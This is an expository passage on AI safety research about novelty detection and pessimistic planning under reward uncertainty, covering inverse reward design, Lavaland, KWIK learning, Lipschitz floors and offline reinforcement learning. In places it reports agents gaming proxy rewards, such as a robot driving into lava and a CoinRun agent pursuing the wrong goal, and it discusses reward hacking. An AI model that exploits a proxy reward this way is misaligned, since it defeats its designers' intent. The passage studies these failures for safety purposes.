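The most direct test is to measure how far a new state is from the known ones. For a single feature, an agent can count standard deviations. If the burritos it has seen weigh 300 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 20, a 360-gram burrito is three standard deviations away. For several features, a common measure is the *Mahalanobis distance* d, given by

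d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here x lists the new state's features, μ lists their averages, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose heavier burritos are usually longer, with a correlation of 0.9. A burrito whose weight is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose length is 1.5 below has a distance of 6.7, although neither its weight nor its length is unusual on its own. The agent treats a state as covered if its distance is below some threshold.

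This measure works best when the known states form one roughly elliptical cluster. *Density estimation* measures how many known states lie near the new one, so it can handle clusters of any shape. But it becomes less reliable as the number of features grows, according to *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026).

Any such test depends on which features the agent measures. If it measures only chemical properties, carbon-14 diamond is very close to ordinary diamond, but if it also counts neutrons, the two may be far apart. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong describes novelty as a continuum from a car in a new color to a change of ontology. A good test should ignore the car's color but perhaps not the diamond's neutrons, partly because of what people value.

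Familiar features can also appear in a new combination. Armstrong imagines a system that learns from pictures in which every smiling person is captioned "happy" and every unsmiling person "sad". It could earn its reward by relying on either the face or the caption. If it later learns to edit captions, it can produce an unsmiling person with the caption "happy". Checking the face and the caption separately will not show that this picture is new, because the system has seen both before.

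### Disagreement among models that fit

An agent can also keep every rule that fits its examples and check whether those rules all give the same answer for a new case. Taylor and colleagues describe a formal version called KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner answers only when all its remaining rules give the same answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", and a person supplies the answer.

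In the number example, all four rules admit 13 and reject 6, but they disagree about 7. If the learner asks about 7, the answer will eliminate at least one rule. The same is true of any number the remaining rules disagree about, so the learner needs at most three answers before the remaining rules agree about every number.

This is close to the pessimistic rule. If admission counts as 1 and rejection as 0, a number's lowest value is 1 only when every rule in the plausible set admits it. The result depends heavily on which rules are in the set. If "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is included, the rules never unanimously admit a new number. Without it, they all admit 7, 11 and 17.

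KWIK learning's guarantees hold only if the set of rules includes a correct one. Otherwise, as when an agent has never heard of neutrons, the rules can all agree on a wrong answer. Computation is also an obstacle, because when Taylor and colleagues wrote, researchers knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple kinds of rules.

Armstrong suggests using unlabeled data to find the rules worth considering. In one of his tests, a picture of two zeros, one above the other, is labeled "zero", and a picture of two ones is labeled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could base its answer on any of hundreds of curves and strokes. If the program is then given many unlabeled pictures of a zero above a one, it can infer that the top and bottom digits can differ, and keep one rule for the top digit and one for the bottom. If the pictures instead mix the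 left half of one digit with the right half of another, different rules become relevant.

With neural networks, designers usually approximate this test by training several networks on different samples of the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than the test itself would give, because networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

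### A theory's range of validity

Some scientific theories come with an estimate of where they stop being accurate. Physicists call a theory *effective* if it describes the world well at some scales while leaving out details that matter at others. For example, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is the first term of a series in v/c, an object's speed divided by the speed of light. The second term is ¾(v/c)² times the first, so at a tenth of the speed of light, leaving out the later terms causes an error of about 0.75%.

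Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory*, write the general form of such a series as

X = X₀(c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + …).

X is the quantity that physicists want to predict, and X₀ is its typical size. Q is the ratio of the scale they are probing, such as a particle's momentum, to the theory's cutoff, the scale at which physics missing from the theory becomes important. If they stop the series at the Qᵏ term and Q is small, the error is about X₀cₖ₊₁Qᵏ⁺¹. They haven't calculated cₖ₊₁, but experience suggests that the coefficients are usually around 1, an assumption known as *naturalness*. The error is then about Qᵏ⁺¹ as a fraction of X₀.

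*Antinucleon–nucleon interaction at next-to-next-to-leading order in covariant chiral effective field theory* (2026) applies this method to collisions between particles of matter and antimatter, with a cutoff of 700 MeV and terms up to Q³. At a collision energy of 50 MeV, Q is about 0.22 and the first missing term, Q⁴, is about 0.2%. At 200 MeV, Q is 0.44 and the missing term is nearly 4%. At about 1,040 MeV, Q reaches 1, so later terms stop shrinking and the theory is no longer reliable.

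An agent could calculate Q for an action before taking it, even if nobody has tried anything similar. To do so, it has to know the cutoff, which physicists call the breakdown scale. *Scattering Observables from Few-Body Densities and Application in Light Nuclei* (2026) explains that the lightest particles missing from the theory set this scale. An agent that doesn't know what is missing can't calculate the scale directly. Furnstahl and colleagues note that physicists sometimes have to infer it from how the series behaves.

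The limit also depends on what is being calculated. *Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for gA and mN* (2025) estimates it at about 230 MeV for a quantity that helps determine how fast neutrons decay, and at 490 MeV for the mass of a proton or neutron. Earlier work on collisions between these particles put it at about 600 MeV.

More importantly, the series limits errors of prediction, not errors of value. The diamond author's atomic theory predicts the chemistry of carbon-14 almost perfectly, yet the value of the diamond could still fall from 10 to 0. Many past calculations support naturalness, which is an assumption about physical quantities, but no similar evidence shows that a small physical change causes only a small change in value. Conversely, the discovery of nuclei showed that the old atomic theory was incomplete but gave the author no reason to value ordinary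 diamond less.

Some safety proofs assume that value changes gradually. One result in Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026) assumes that rewards are *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that the difference in reward between two states is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Plaut's example is two X-rays, with spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm, which probably indicate similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, he says, a better measure of distance would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The assumption then becomes that such a measure exists and that the agent's test matches it. Plaut calls it an open question whether standard novelty detectors match such a measure.

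### How well agents detect novelty

Recent experiments show that detectors can recognize many faults in simulated agents, though they miss some kinds and raise many false alarms. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues introduced nine kinds of fault into simulated moon landings and compared eight detectors. They measured how often a detector gave a higher novelty score to a moment after the fault began than to the same moment in a normal run. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

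No detector was best for every fault. The best detectors scored at least 0.998 when the sensors were noisy or lost some readings. When observations arrived a few steps late, the best score was only 0.697, because an old observation looks normal by itself. To catch 95% of those moments, that detector would also have to flag 85% of normal ones. The hardest fault to detect weakened the lander's movement only while its main engine was firing, and the best score for it was 0.636.

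Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, later tested 15 detectors on agents in six simulated environments, including walking robots and a simple video game. The main results cover four faults: noisy sensors, missing readings, a sudden shift in readings, and stuck controls.

| Detector | Average score | Normal moments flagged when catching 95% of faulty ones |
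|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 39% |
| Density | 0.715 | 61% |
| Disagreement among models | 0.864 | 35% |
| Best detector | 0.958 | 13% |

Even a 13% false-alarm rate would be a problem if faults were rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 moments are faulty. The best detector would catch 95 of them but also flag about 1,270 normal moments, so only 7% of its alarms would be real. Late observations also remained difficult. The best detector scored about 0.68 in the two environments where the researchers tested them.

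The best detector uses one model to predict each next state from the current state and action, and another to reconstruct the previous state. It flags steps where the relation between the two models' results is unusual. A simpler version with only the first model did about as well, and Mittag and colleagues recommend it. Both versions compare a prediction with what actually happened, so they can raise an alarm only after the agent has acted. But a pessimistic planner has to evaluate states it is only considering. Those states come from the agent's own model, so there is no outside observation to compare them with. The agent can apply distance, density and disagreement tests to imagined states, but those tests did worse.

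These faults also change what the agent observes or what its actions do, but not its goal. Plaut reports an experiment closer to the coverage problem. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Its training was consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the wall, so it couldn't tell which one the designers meant.

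The researchers then let the agent hand control to an expert when a detector flagged the situation as unfamiliar. A detector based on disagreement among models did no better than handing over control at random, and neither did one that measures how far a state lies outside the region containing the training data. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors are usually used to detect.

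The best method gave the agent a fixed chance of asking for help at every step. An agent that had missed the coin kept playing, so it was likely to ask eventually. This worked because reaching the wall did no harm in this game. The method would not help if pursuing the wrong goal caused damage right away.

### Extending a concept step by step

According to an argument from 2022, a method that could extend a concept beyond its examples without ever making a dangerous mistake would be implausibly powerful.

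The argument imagines a diamond in a vault and an AI system that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. People answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" for a set of easy cases. *Automated ontology identification* is a method that uses those answers to find a *reporter*, a program that reads the system's internal calculations and answers the same question. The reporter must meet two requirements:

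- It never answers yes when the correct answer is no, though it may answer no when the correct answer is yes.
- It correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

Without the requirement to answer a new case, the reporter could memorize the easy ones. But if it meets both requirements, its new yes answers are certain to be correct, so people can add them to the easy set. They can then train a new system on the larger set, find a new reporter, and repeat. If they can always find a suitable system, they can continue until they have covered every case, and a limited set of easy answers would have produced an oracle that is right about everything.

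The argument's proponents did not prove that the process would get that far, or that such an oracle is impossible. They find the oracle implausible because people extend their concepts partly according to their values. In one of their examples, the organizers of a paragliding event had to decide how to classify a very experienced foreign pilot who came without a local license, much as someone has to decide whether Hart's park rule covers roller skates. The easy answers about the diamond contain no information about anyone's values, so it is unclear where the oracle would get that information.

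The process also depends on a perfect guarantee. If each new reporter independently had a 0.1% chance of giving a false yes, the chance of no mistakes after 1,000 rounds would be only 37%. The proponents suspect that a considerably weaker guarantee would still let the process continue, but they have not shown this.

Their clearest example of a value-dependent boundary is a mirror-image dog. Suppose a robotic surgeon plans to swap left and right throughout a dog's body, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules would think the operation had succeeded, and even an autopsy might reveal nothing wrong. Moving or rotating the dog would be harmless, and so would turning a diamond into its mirror image. Mirroring is the same geometric operation in both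 cases, but it does harm only to the dog because people need different things from a dog than from a diamond.

The usual theories of physics describe a mirror-image dog about as accurately as an ordinary one, so they would give no warning. A distance test would detect the change only if its features included the handedness of molecules. A disagreement test could work if one rule defined health by the condition of the organs, another defined it by whether the dog can live normally, and the agent could predict that the dog would starve.

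Critics of the argument reply that some cases can stay "ambiguous". The reporter doesn't need to decide whether a diamond is still in the vault after a machine has taken it apart and rebuilt it, because a planner can choose a future in which the diamond is clearly there. Similarly, people can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding whether each possible arrangement of molecules is a person. This reply fits the pessimistic rule, which requires only that the definition clearly cover enough good states.

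Another criticism is that people may not always be able to find a suitable system for the next round. If the meaning of "vault" depends on the owner's purposes in some of the full set of cases, the assumption that they always can was doubtful from the start. The oracle's implausibility would then be a reason to reject that assumption, and a more limited extension of the concept could still be possible.

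One critic suggests that the process could also stop early, because any set of examples has a safe extension that includes at least their logical consequences. The proponents answer that an agent can't know where to stop without knowing which changes matter to people. A designer could forbid mirror images, which would protect the dog, with the minor drawback of also forbidding a harmless change to the diamond. But she would first have to know about the danger, and the owner in the example doesn't.

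## How to find the lowest plausible value

Under the pessimistic rule, an agent gives a state it recognizes as unfamiliar the lowest value that any plausible reward function assigns to it. The agent therefore has to work out which reward functions are plausible. It can reason about how the designer came to write her reward function, or assume that similar states have similar values. With either method, choices such as which outcome counts as zero can still reverse the agent's decisions.

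### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favors short routes and prefers dirt to grass. Then the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her function still returns a number for lava, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

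"Inverse Reward Design" proposed treating the proxy reward, the function Alice wrote, as evidence about the reward she intended. She wrote it to get good behavior in a training environment that contained no lava. A function that heavily penalized lava would have produced the same behavior there as one that ignored it. Her choice therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer either function, and both stay in the plausible set.

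The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of dirt cells and grass cells on a path. Let w* be the true weights and w̃ the weights that Alice wrote down. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's paths when it optimizes w̃ in the training environment. The probability that Alice writes w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

The product w*·φ̃ is the true value of the behavior that Alice's function produces. The number β represents how good a designer the robot assumes she is. If one function leads to behavior worth 1 unit more than another's, a robot with β set to 0 assumes Alice is equally likely to write either. With β at 1, it assumes she is 2.7 times as likely to write the better one, and with β at 5, 148 times as likely.

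The robot then reverses the reasoning with Bayes' rule. If P(w) is its prior probability that the true weights are w, its posterior is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) adds up exp(β w·φ) over all the functions Alice could have written, where φ is the average behavior each would have produced. Without Z(w), weights that give every path a high score would look plausible whatever Alice wrote.

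The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry of φ is zero for every function she could have written. The formula therefore always multiplies the lava weight by zero. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's beliefs about lava don't change, and a higher β only makes it surer about dirt and grass.

The method shows which values Alice's choice leaves open, but not how low they might be. A cell of lava is worth −1 at worst if the prior lets each weight lie between −1 and 1, but −100 at worst if the range is −100 to 100. Someone has to choose that range without help from Alice's function.

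Calculating Z(w) exactly is usually impossible, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of functions. The second replaces Z(w) with a total over all possible paths, which is equivalent to the robot learning as if Alice had given it β demonstrations of the behavior φ̃.

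To plan, the robot draws a sample of weights from its posterior and looks for the path whose lowest score across the sample is highest. This is the pessimistic rule with the sample as the plausible set. The robot doesn't need a separate coverage boundary, because scores across the sample vary widely for lava and hardly at all for dirt.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava.

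In the two easier tests, the robot received ready-made features for the terrain. In one test, lava had its own feature, which was absent from the training map. The other test used two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target, so a robot that relied on the wrong sensor would head for the lava. Inverse reward design reduced contact with lava in both tests. In the second, the robot could not determine which sensor Alice's reward should depend on, so it went to the target that both sensors identified.

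In the harder tests, each cell produced 50 measurements drawn from bell curves that depended on its terrain, with no separate feature for lava. Alice valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, she fitted a linear reward directly to measurements from 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. The robot avoided lava about as well as in the easier tests, because reward functions that implicitly penalized lava's unusual measurements explained her choice of reward as well as the one she wrote.

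In the other version, a classifier first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and Alice attached her values to the labels. Every method did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it had a good chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target, which attracted the robot that took the reward literally. Inverse reward design did worse because it had to find a linear function of the measurements that explained behavior based on labels, and work out how uncertain that function was.

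The simulations were small and had no human designers. Like KWIK learning, the method also fails if the truth is not among the candidates it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described only by its red, green and blue values, where probably no weighted sum of the three matches what Alice wants. Even with a good prior, the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as readily as lava.

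### Later versions

Much later work tries to shrink the plausible set by getting more information from the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward function until the program picks the best flight on offer, a $7 nonstop. Because the program never wrongly picked an overnight flight, her function doesn't mention them, and the program later buys one.

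The program can know that the $7 flight is best without knowing how Alice would rank the others. It therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that favors a $6 overnight flight and one that favors an $8 daytime flight. When she chooses the second, it learns that she minds flying overnight. The program selects the questions it expects to be most informative. In simulations, small questions like this led to better choices in new environments than the original method did, after as few as five answers. However, the program planned with its average estimate of the reward, not the lowest plausible one.

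In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers wrote a separate reward function for each training environment, and inverse reward design combined them. This took 25.7% less time than writing a single function for all the environments, and it reduced *regret*, the gap between the value the robot achieved and the best it could have achieved, by 43.6% on average. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), people compare the behavior a written reward produces with that of a reference policy, and the method corrects the reward only where it was too high.

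*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) used demonstrations instead of a written reward. A person drove a simulated robot through part of a village, staying mostly on asphalt and never encountering mud. The robot then gave each terrain a weight from −2 to 1. It was to use the lowest value, −2, if its uncertainty about a weight was above a threshold, and the average of its posterior otherwise.

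In three tests, a standard learning method sent the robot through mud for 31%, 17% and 90% of the journey. With the new method and no prior preference among terrains, the figures were 21%, 0% and 0%. Avoiding the mud made the second route more than 60% longer.

The robot succeeded without using the floor value. Its uncertainty about mud was 0.981 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the threshold of 0.99, so it used the average weight of −0.69. This made mud less attractive than grass, at −0.26, whereas the standard method had left mud at its starting value of 0. With a threshold of 0.95, both mud and grass would have received −2, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer grass.

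*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines questions with cautious planning. The agent collects several environments into a batch and asks the same question about each. It updates its beliefs after every answer and carries them over to the next batch. In simulated 12 × 12 grids, it identified the true reward exactly after 10 to 30 updates, depending on the size and number of batches. When it asked about only one environment, it came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never identified the reward completely. When each new batch introduced features the agent had never seen, it needed about 40 updates. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions, which a person would find much harder to answer.

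Liampas also compared two ways to plan cautiously while the agent was still learning. One used the lowest reward given by any of 10 or 100 sampled reward functions. The other used the average reward minus k times the variance, a measure of how widely the sampled rewards differ. The second method, with k = 1, gave the best balance of reward and certainty.

A variance penalty can make an agent choose an option that is worse than another under every plausible reward. Suppose one option is certainly worth −5, and another is equally likely to be worth 0 or 4. The second has an average of 2 and a variance of 4. With k = 2, its score is 2 − 8 = −6, so the agent chooses the certain −5. Liampas acknowledges that a large penalty could make an agent choose a harmful action because it is sure of the result. An agent that compares the lowest plausible values, −5 and 0, would choose the second option.

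A version from 2026 drops the model of how a designer writes a reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a *reference policy*, an existing way of acting that supplies the data. Their plausible set contains every reward that has a given correlation, r, with the proxy reward in the situations this policy encounters. They set each reward's average under the reference policy to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. For a new policy that visits only those situations, the lowest plausible value is then

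r·m − √(1 − r²) · √(D − m²).

Here m is the new policy's average proxy reward, and D measures how differently it divides its time among situations compared with the reference policy. The reference policy has m = 0 and D = 0, so its floor is 0. Suppose a new policy has m = 1 and D = 2. If r is 0.9, its floor is about 0.46, which is higher than the reference policy's. If r is 0.6, its floor is −0.2, so the agent should keep the reference policy.

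Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and the training of a language model. Its worst-case results beat those of an earlier method that only penalizes departures from the reference policy, and its true rewards were competitive. Like β, r expresses how far the agent should trust the designer's function, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. That value was 0.3 for traffic control and 0.9 for a glucose-monitoring task.

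### Rewards need a reference point

Adding 10 to the value of every option doesn't change which option a reward function ranks highest. But it can change a pessimistic agent's choice if the agent adds 10 under only one of several plausible functions. Suppose option A is worth 5 under one plausible function and −1 under another, while option B is worth 1 under both. The agent chooses B, because B's lowest value is 1 and A's is −1. Adding 10 to both options under the second function raises A's lowest value to 5 and leaves B's at 1, so the agent chooses A instead. The agent can make the two functions comparable by shifting each one so that the same option is worth 0 under both.

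| Option fixed at 0 | A's possible values | B's possible values | Floor of A | Floor of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 or −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | B |
| A | 0 | −4 or 2 | 0 | −4 | A |

Both rows describe the same preferences, since the difference between A and B under each reward is the same, but the pessimistic rule favors whichever option has a fixed value of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the rule always chooses such an option unless another is better under every plausible reward. The reference point is therefore the agent's default, and choosing it deserves as much care as choosing the plausible set.

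They compared three reference points for Lavaland:

- **The initial state.** If the robot's starting position has a value of 0 under every reward, the robot tends to stay where it is when the rewards disagree strongly about everything else.
- **Behavior in training.** If the average behavior from the training environment has a value of 0, the robot tries to reproduce that behavior.
- **The other available paths.** The robot subtracts log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ from each path's score, where the integral runs over all possible paths ξ. This amount is large for a reward under which many paths score well, so the robot judges each path by how it compares with the alternatives.

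Behavior in training worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this was because the training and test maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a path like those it already knew. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation. For example, a robot in a burning building shouldn't use its starting position.

A demonstrator's behavior can also serve as the baseline for measuring value. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) describes a grid of white and red cells in which the demonstrator visited only white ones. Without a baseline, the agent had to guard against the possibility that white cells carried a penalty and red cells only a slightly larger one. When it measured its results against the demonstrator's, rewards that would draw it into red cells became the greater risk, so it followed the demonstrator more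 closely. For training language models from human feedback, a method in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) uses a reference policy as the baseline, subtracting that policy's value under each plausible reward before taking the minimum.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes minimax regret instead. The agent calculates each policy's regret under every plausible reward and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, A's regret is 0 or 2 and B's is 4 or 0, so the agent picks A. The chosen policy's largest regret, here 2, also indicates whether the agent knows enough to act. If it is too high, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback.

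Regret removes the need to pick a single reference option, but it makes the choice depend on the whole list of options. Suppose the agent discovers option C, worth 0 under the first reward and 5 under the second. The largest regrets are now 6 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C, so the agent switches from A to B, although the values of A and B have not changed.

The units matter too. Suppose A is worth 6 under one plausible reward and 1 under another, while C is worth 2 and 3, all relative to the same zero. A's floor is 1 and C's is 2, so the agent picks C. Multiplying the second reward by 3 doesn't change how it ranks the options, but it raises A's floor to 3 and leaves C's at 2, so the agent picks A. Liu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving all plausible rewards the same standard deviation under the reference policy. This is a convention for weighing one reward against another, and the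 designer's preferences don't determine it.

### The minimum per step or per trajectory

When a plan has many steps, the agent must also decide when to take the minimum. It can look for the single plausible reward under which the whole trajectory has the lowest total:

min over w of Σₜ w·φ(sₜ).

Or it can find the lowest plausible reward for each state separately and add up the results:

Σₜ min over w of w·φ(sₜ).

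Suppose a path crosses one patch of red sand and one of blue sand. Under one plausible reward, red sand is worth −3 and blue sand 1, and under the other the values are reversed. The whole path is worth −2 either way, so an agent that takes the minimum over whole trajectories values it at −2. An agent that takes the minimum at each step counts −3 twice and values it at −6. If a familiar detour is worth −4, the first agent crosses the sand and the second takes the detour, even though no plausible reward makes both colors worth −3.

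Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found that taking the minimum per step worked substantially better in Lavaland than taking it per trajectory. They suspect this was because they approximated the posterior with a limited sample of plausible rewards. Taking the minimum per step requires only that one sampled reward makes lava bad, another makes some other terrain bad, and so on, whereas taking it per trajectory requires a single sampled reward that captures the worst case for every terrain at once.

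The difference can be large. Suppose each of four unfamiliar terrains is bad under 10% of plausible rewards, independently of the others. In a sample of 100 rewards, each terrain is almost certainly bad under at least one, but the chance that at least one reward makes all four bad is only about 1%.

The result doesn't show that the minimum per step is better in principle, because its extra pessimism may simply have compensated for a small sample. It is more practical, though, since it gives each state a fixed value that an ordinary planning program can use. The minimum per trajectory can't always be split into fixed values for each state, because the worst reward for one path may not be the worst for another.

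### A floor based on distance

An agent can find a floor without modeling the designer if value is Lipschitz continuous and the agent knows L, a limit on how much value changes per unit of distance. If it also knows the values U(xᵢ) of some states xᵢ, the floor at a new state x is

max over i of [U(xᵢ) − L·d(x, xᵢ)],

where d is the distance between two states. Each known state guarantees that x is worth at least a certain amount, and the agent uses the best guarantee. Similarly, the ceiling is the minimum of U(xᵢ) + L·d(x, xᵢ).

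For example, let the states be points on a line, with U(0) = 4, U(3) = 5 and L = 2. At x = 5, the lower limits from the two points are 4 − 10 = −6 and 5 − 4 = 1, so the floor is 1. The upper limits are 4 + 10 = 14 and 5 + 4 = 9, so the ceiling is 9. At x = 4, the floor is 3 and the ceiling is 7. At x = 10, the floor is −9 and the ceiling is 19.

*Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* (Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau, 2026) restates the classical theorem behind these formulas. Every function that agrees with the known values and changes by at most L per unit lies between the floor and the ceiling. The floor is one such function, so no higher guarantee is possible. The gap between floor and ceiling is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest known state. At x = 5, this limit is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which equals the actual gap.

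With this method, pessimism increases gradually, so a state close to a known one loses little value, and the agent doesn't need to decide whether that state is covered. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) applies the same idea to total future reward, using recorded experience to calculate limits on how well a policy could do.

The lowest plausible value at x = 5 is 5 − 2L, so it depends on L. L must be at least 1/3, because the known values of U rise by 1 over a distance of 3, but those values put no upper limit on L. If a familiar option is worth 3, the agent should prefer the state at x = 5 only if 5 − 2L is more than 3, which means that L is less than 1.

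Engineers face this problem when they test settings on real equipment. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines SafeOpt, an algorithm used in robotics and in adjusting electrical stimulation of the brain. SafeOpt starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new one only if its floor is above a safety threshold. With a threshold of 2 in the example above, it could go as far as x = 4.5. If the value there were also 5, it could then go as far as x = 6.

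SafeOpt can't estimate L by experimenting, because the experiments would already have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Those sources can be used to put an upper bound on how fast a motor heats up, but it is hard to see how they could be used to bound how fast a person's approval falls.

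The known values may also be inexact, so SafeOpt subtracts L·d from a lower estimate of each measured value. Common implementations calculate that estimate with a rule of thumb. Fiedler and colleagues ran such an implementation 10,000 times with a valid L, and it crossed the safety threshold in 2,862 runs.

The choice of distance matters as much as L. Sanjuan and colleagues learn each feature's weight in the distance from data, and they allow a weight of zero. If the number of neutrons had no weight, carbon-14 diamond would be at distance 0 from ordinary diamond, and its floor would be the full 10 for any L. If each extra neutron added 1 to the distance, carbon-14 diamond would be at distance 2, and its floor would be 8 with L = 1 but 0 with L = 5.

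### Values with no lower limit

The distance-based floor is finite at any finite distance from a known state, but other sets of plausible functions may give an unfamiliar state arbitrarily low values. That state then has no floor, and neither does any plan with even a tiny chance of reaching it, so the agent can't rank such plans against one another.

This happens in the method of Liu and colleagues. Their plausible set limits rewards only in situations that the reference policy visits, and elsewhere a reward can be "arbitrarily poor". Their guarantee applies only to policies that stay within the visited situations. Some of the policies they trained did not, so Liu and colleagues excluded the affected runs from the worst-case scores and separately reported how much time each policy spent outside. The worst-case scores therefore don't measure behavior outside the visited situations.

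The simplest remedy is to assume a limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the true reward of every outcome lies between −1 and 1, and Lazzati and Metelli use a range from 0 to 1. But the assumed limit can determine the choice, as the bottom of the range did for the catch-all state.

The agent can also restrict the plausible set to weighted sums of known features. What it has learned about the weights in familiar situations then limits the plausible values of unfamiliar combinations. Liu and colleagues tried this partly because an unrestricted worst case can be unrealistic. This restriction gave the best results when the true reward used only the known features, but its advantage shrank when the true reward also depended on features missing from training.

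Another option is a soft minimum, which takes probabilities into account. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the formula

−κ log E[exp(−r/κ)],

where r is the uncertain reward and E denotes an average over the agent's beliefs. It is the result of a game in which an opponent may shift probability toward low rewards but pays a price for departing from those beliefs. A higher κ makes the shift more expensive. The soft minimum is never above the average reward, and it moves toward the lowest possible reward as κ approaches 0.

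In the diamond example, ordinary diamond is worth 10, and the agent gives carbon-14 diamond an 11/12 chance of being worth 12 and a 1/12 chance of being worth 0. With κ = 10, the soft minimum for carbon-14 diamond is about 10.2, so the agent still prefers it. With κ = 5, the soft minimum is about 9.0, so the agent makes ordinary diamond.

If the agent's beliefs follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the soft minimum is μ − σ²/(2κ), which is finite even though a bell curve has no minimum. But if the probability of extremely bad values falls off too slowly, the average of exp(−r/κ) is infinite and the soft minimum doesn't exist either. An agent has little evidence about how likely disasters are in states that nobody has considered.

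Taking the minimum over a random sample, as in Lavaland, also always gives a finite answer, but that answer depends on the sample size. For a bell curve, the lowest of 10 samples is about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5. A designer who gives the agent more computing power to draw more samples and better estimate the lowest plausible value will therefore also make it more pessimistic, without any new evidence.

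Comparing the agent with a demonstrator can sometimes remove the problem. According to *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), uncertainty about a feature's weight doesn't affect the comparison if both encounter that feature equally often. For example, if both cross two cells of an unknown terrain, the terrain's value cancels out, even if it has no lower limit. If the agent crosses a third cell, one copy of the unknown value remains, and the agent's plan again has no lowest plausible value.

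## Lower confidence bounds in learning from fixed data

A designer can set the lowest plausible value of an unfamiliar option from the amount of evidence about it, instead of assuming how bad it could be. Statisticians do this with a *lower confidence bound*, which is an estimate minus a margin that is larger when there is less data. Much of the theory comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a policy from recorded data and cannot try actions out. Researchers in this field have worked out when it helps to pick the option with the highest bound, and how much can be lost by doing so.

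### Errors that nobody corrects

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts offline learning with online learning, in which an agent acts, sees the result and adjusts. An offline agent has only a fixed set of records that other policies produced. For example, a program might learn from hospital records because nobody would let it experiment on patients.

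The records rarely include every action in every state. An online agent that overestimates an untried action will soon try it and find out, whereas an offline agent never does. It also spreads the error to other estimates, because it calculates the value of one action from the value of the best-looking action in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

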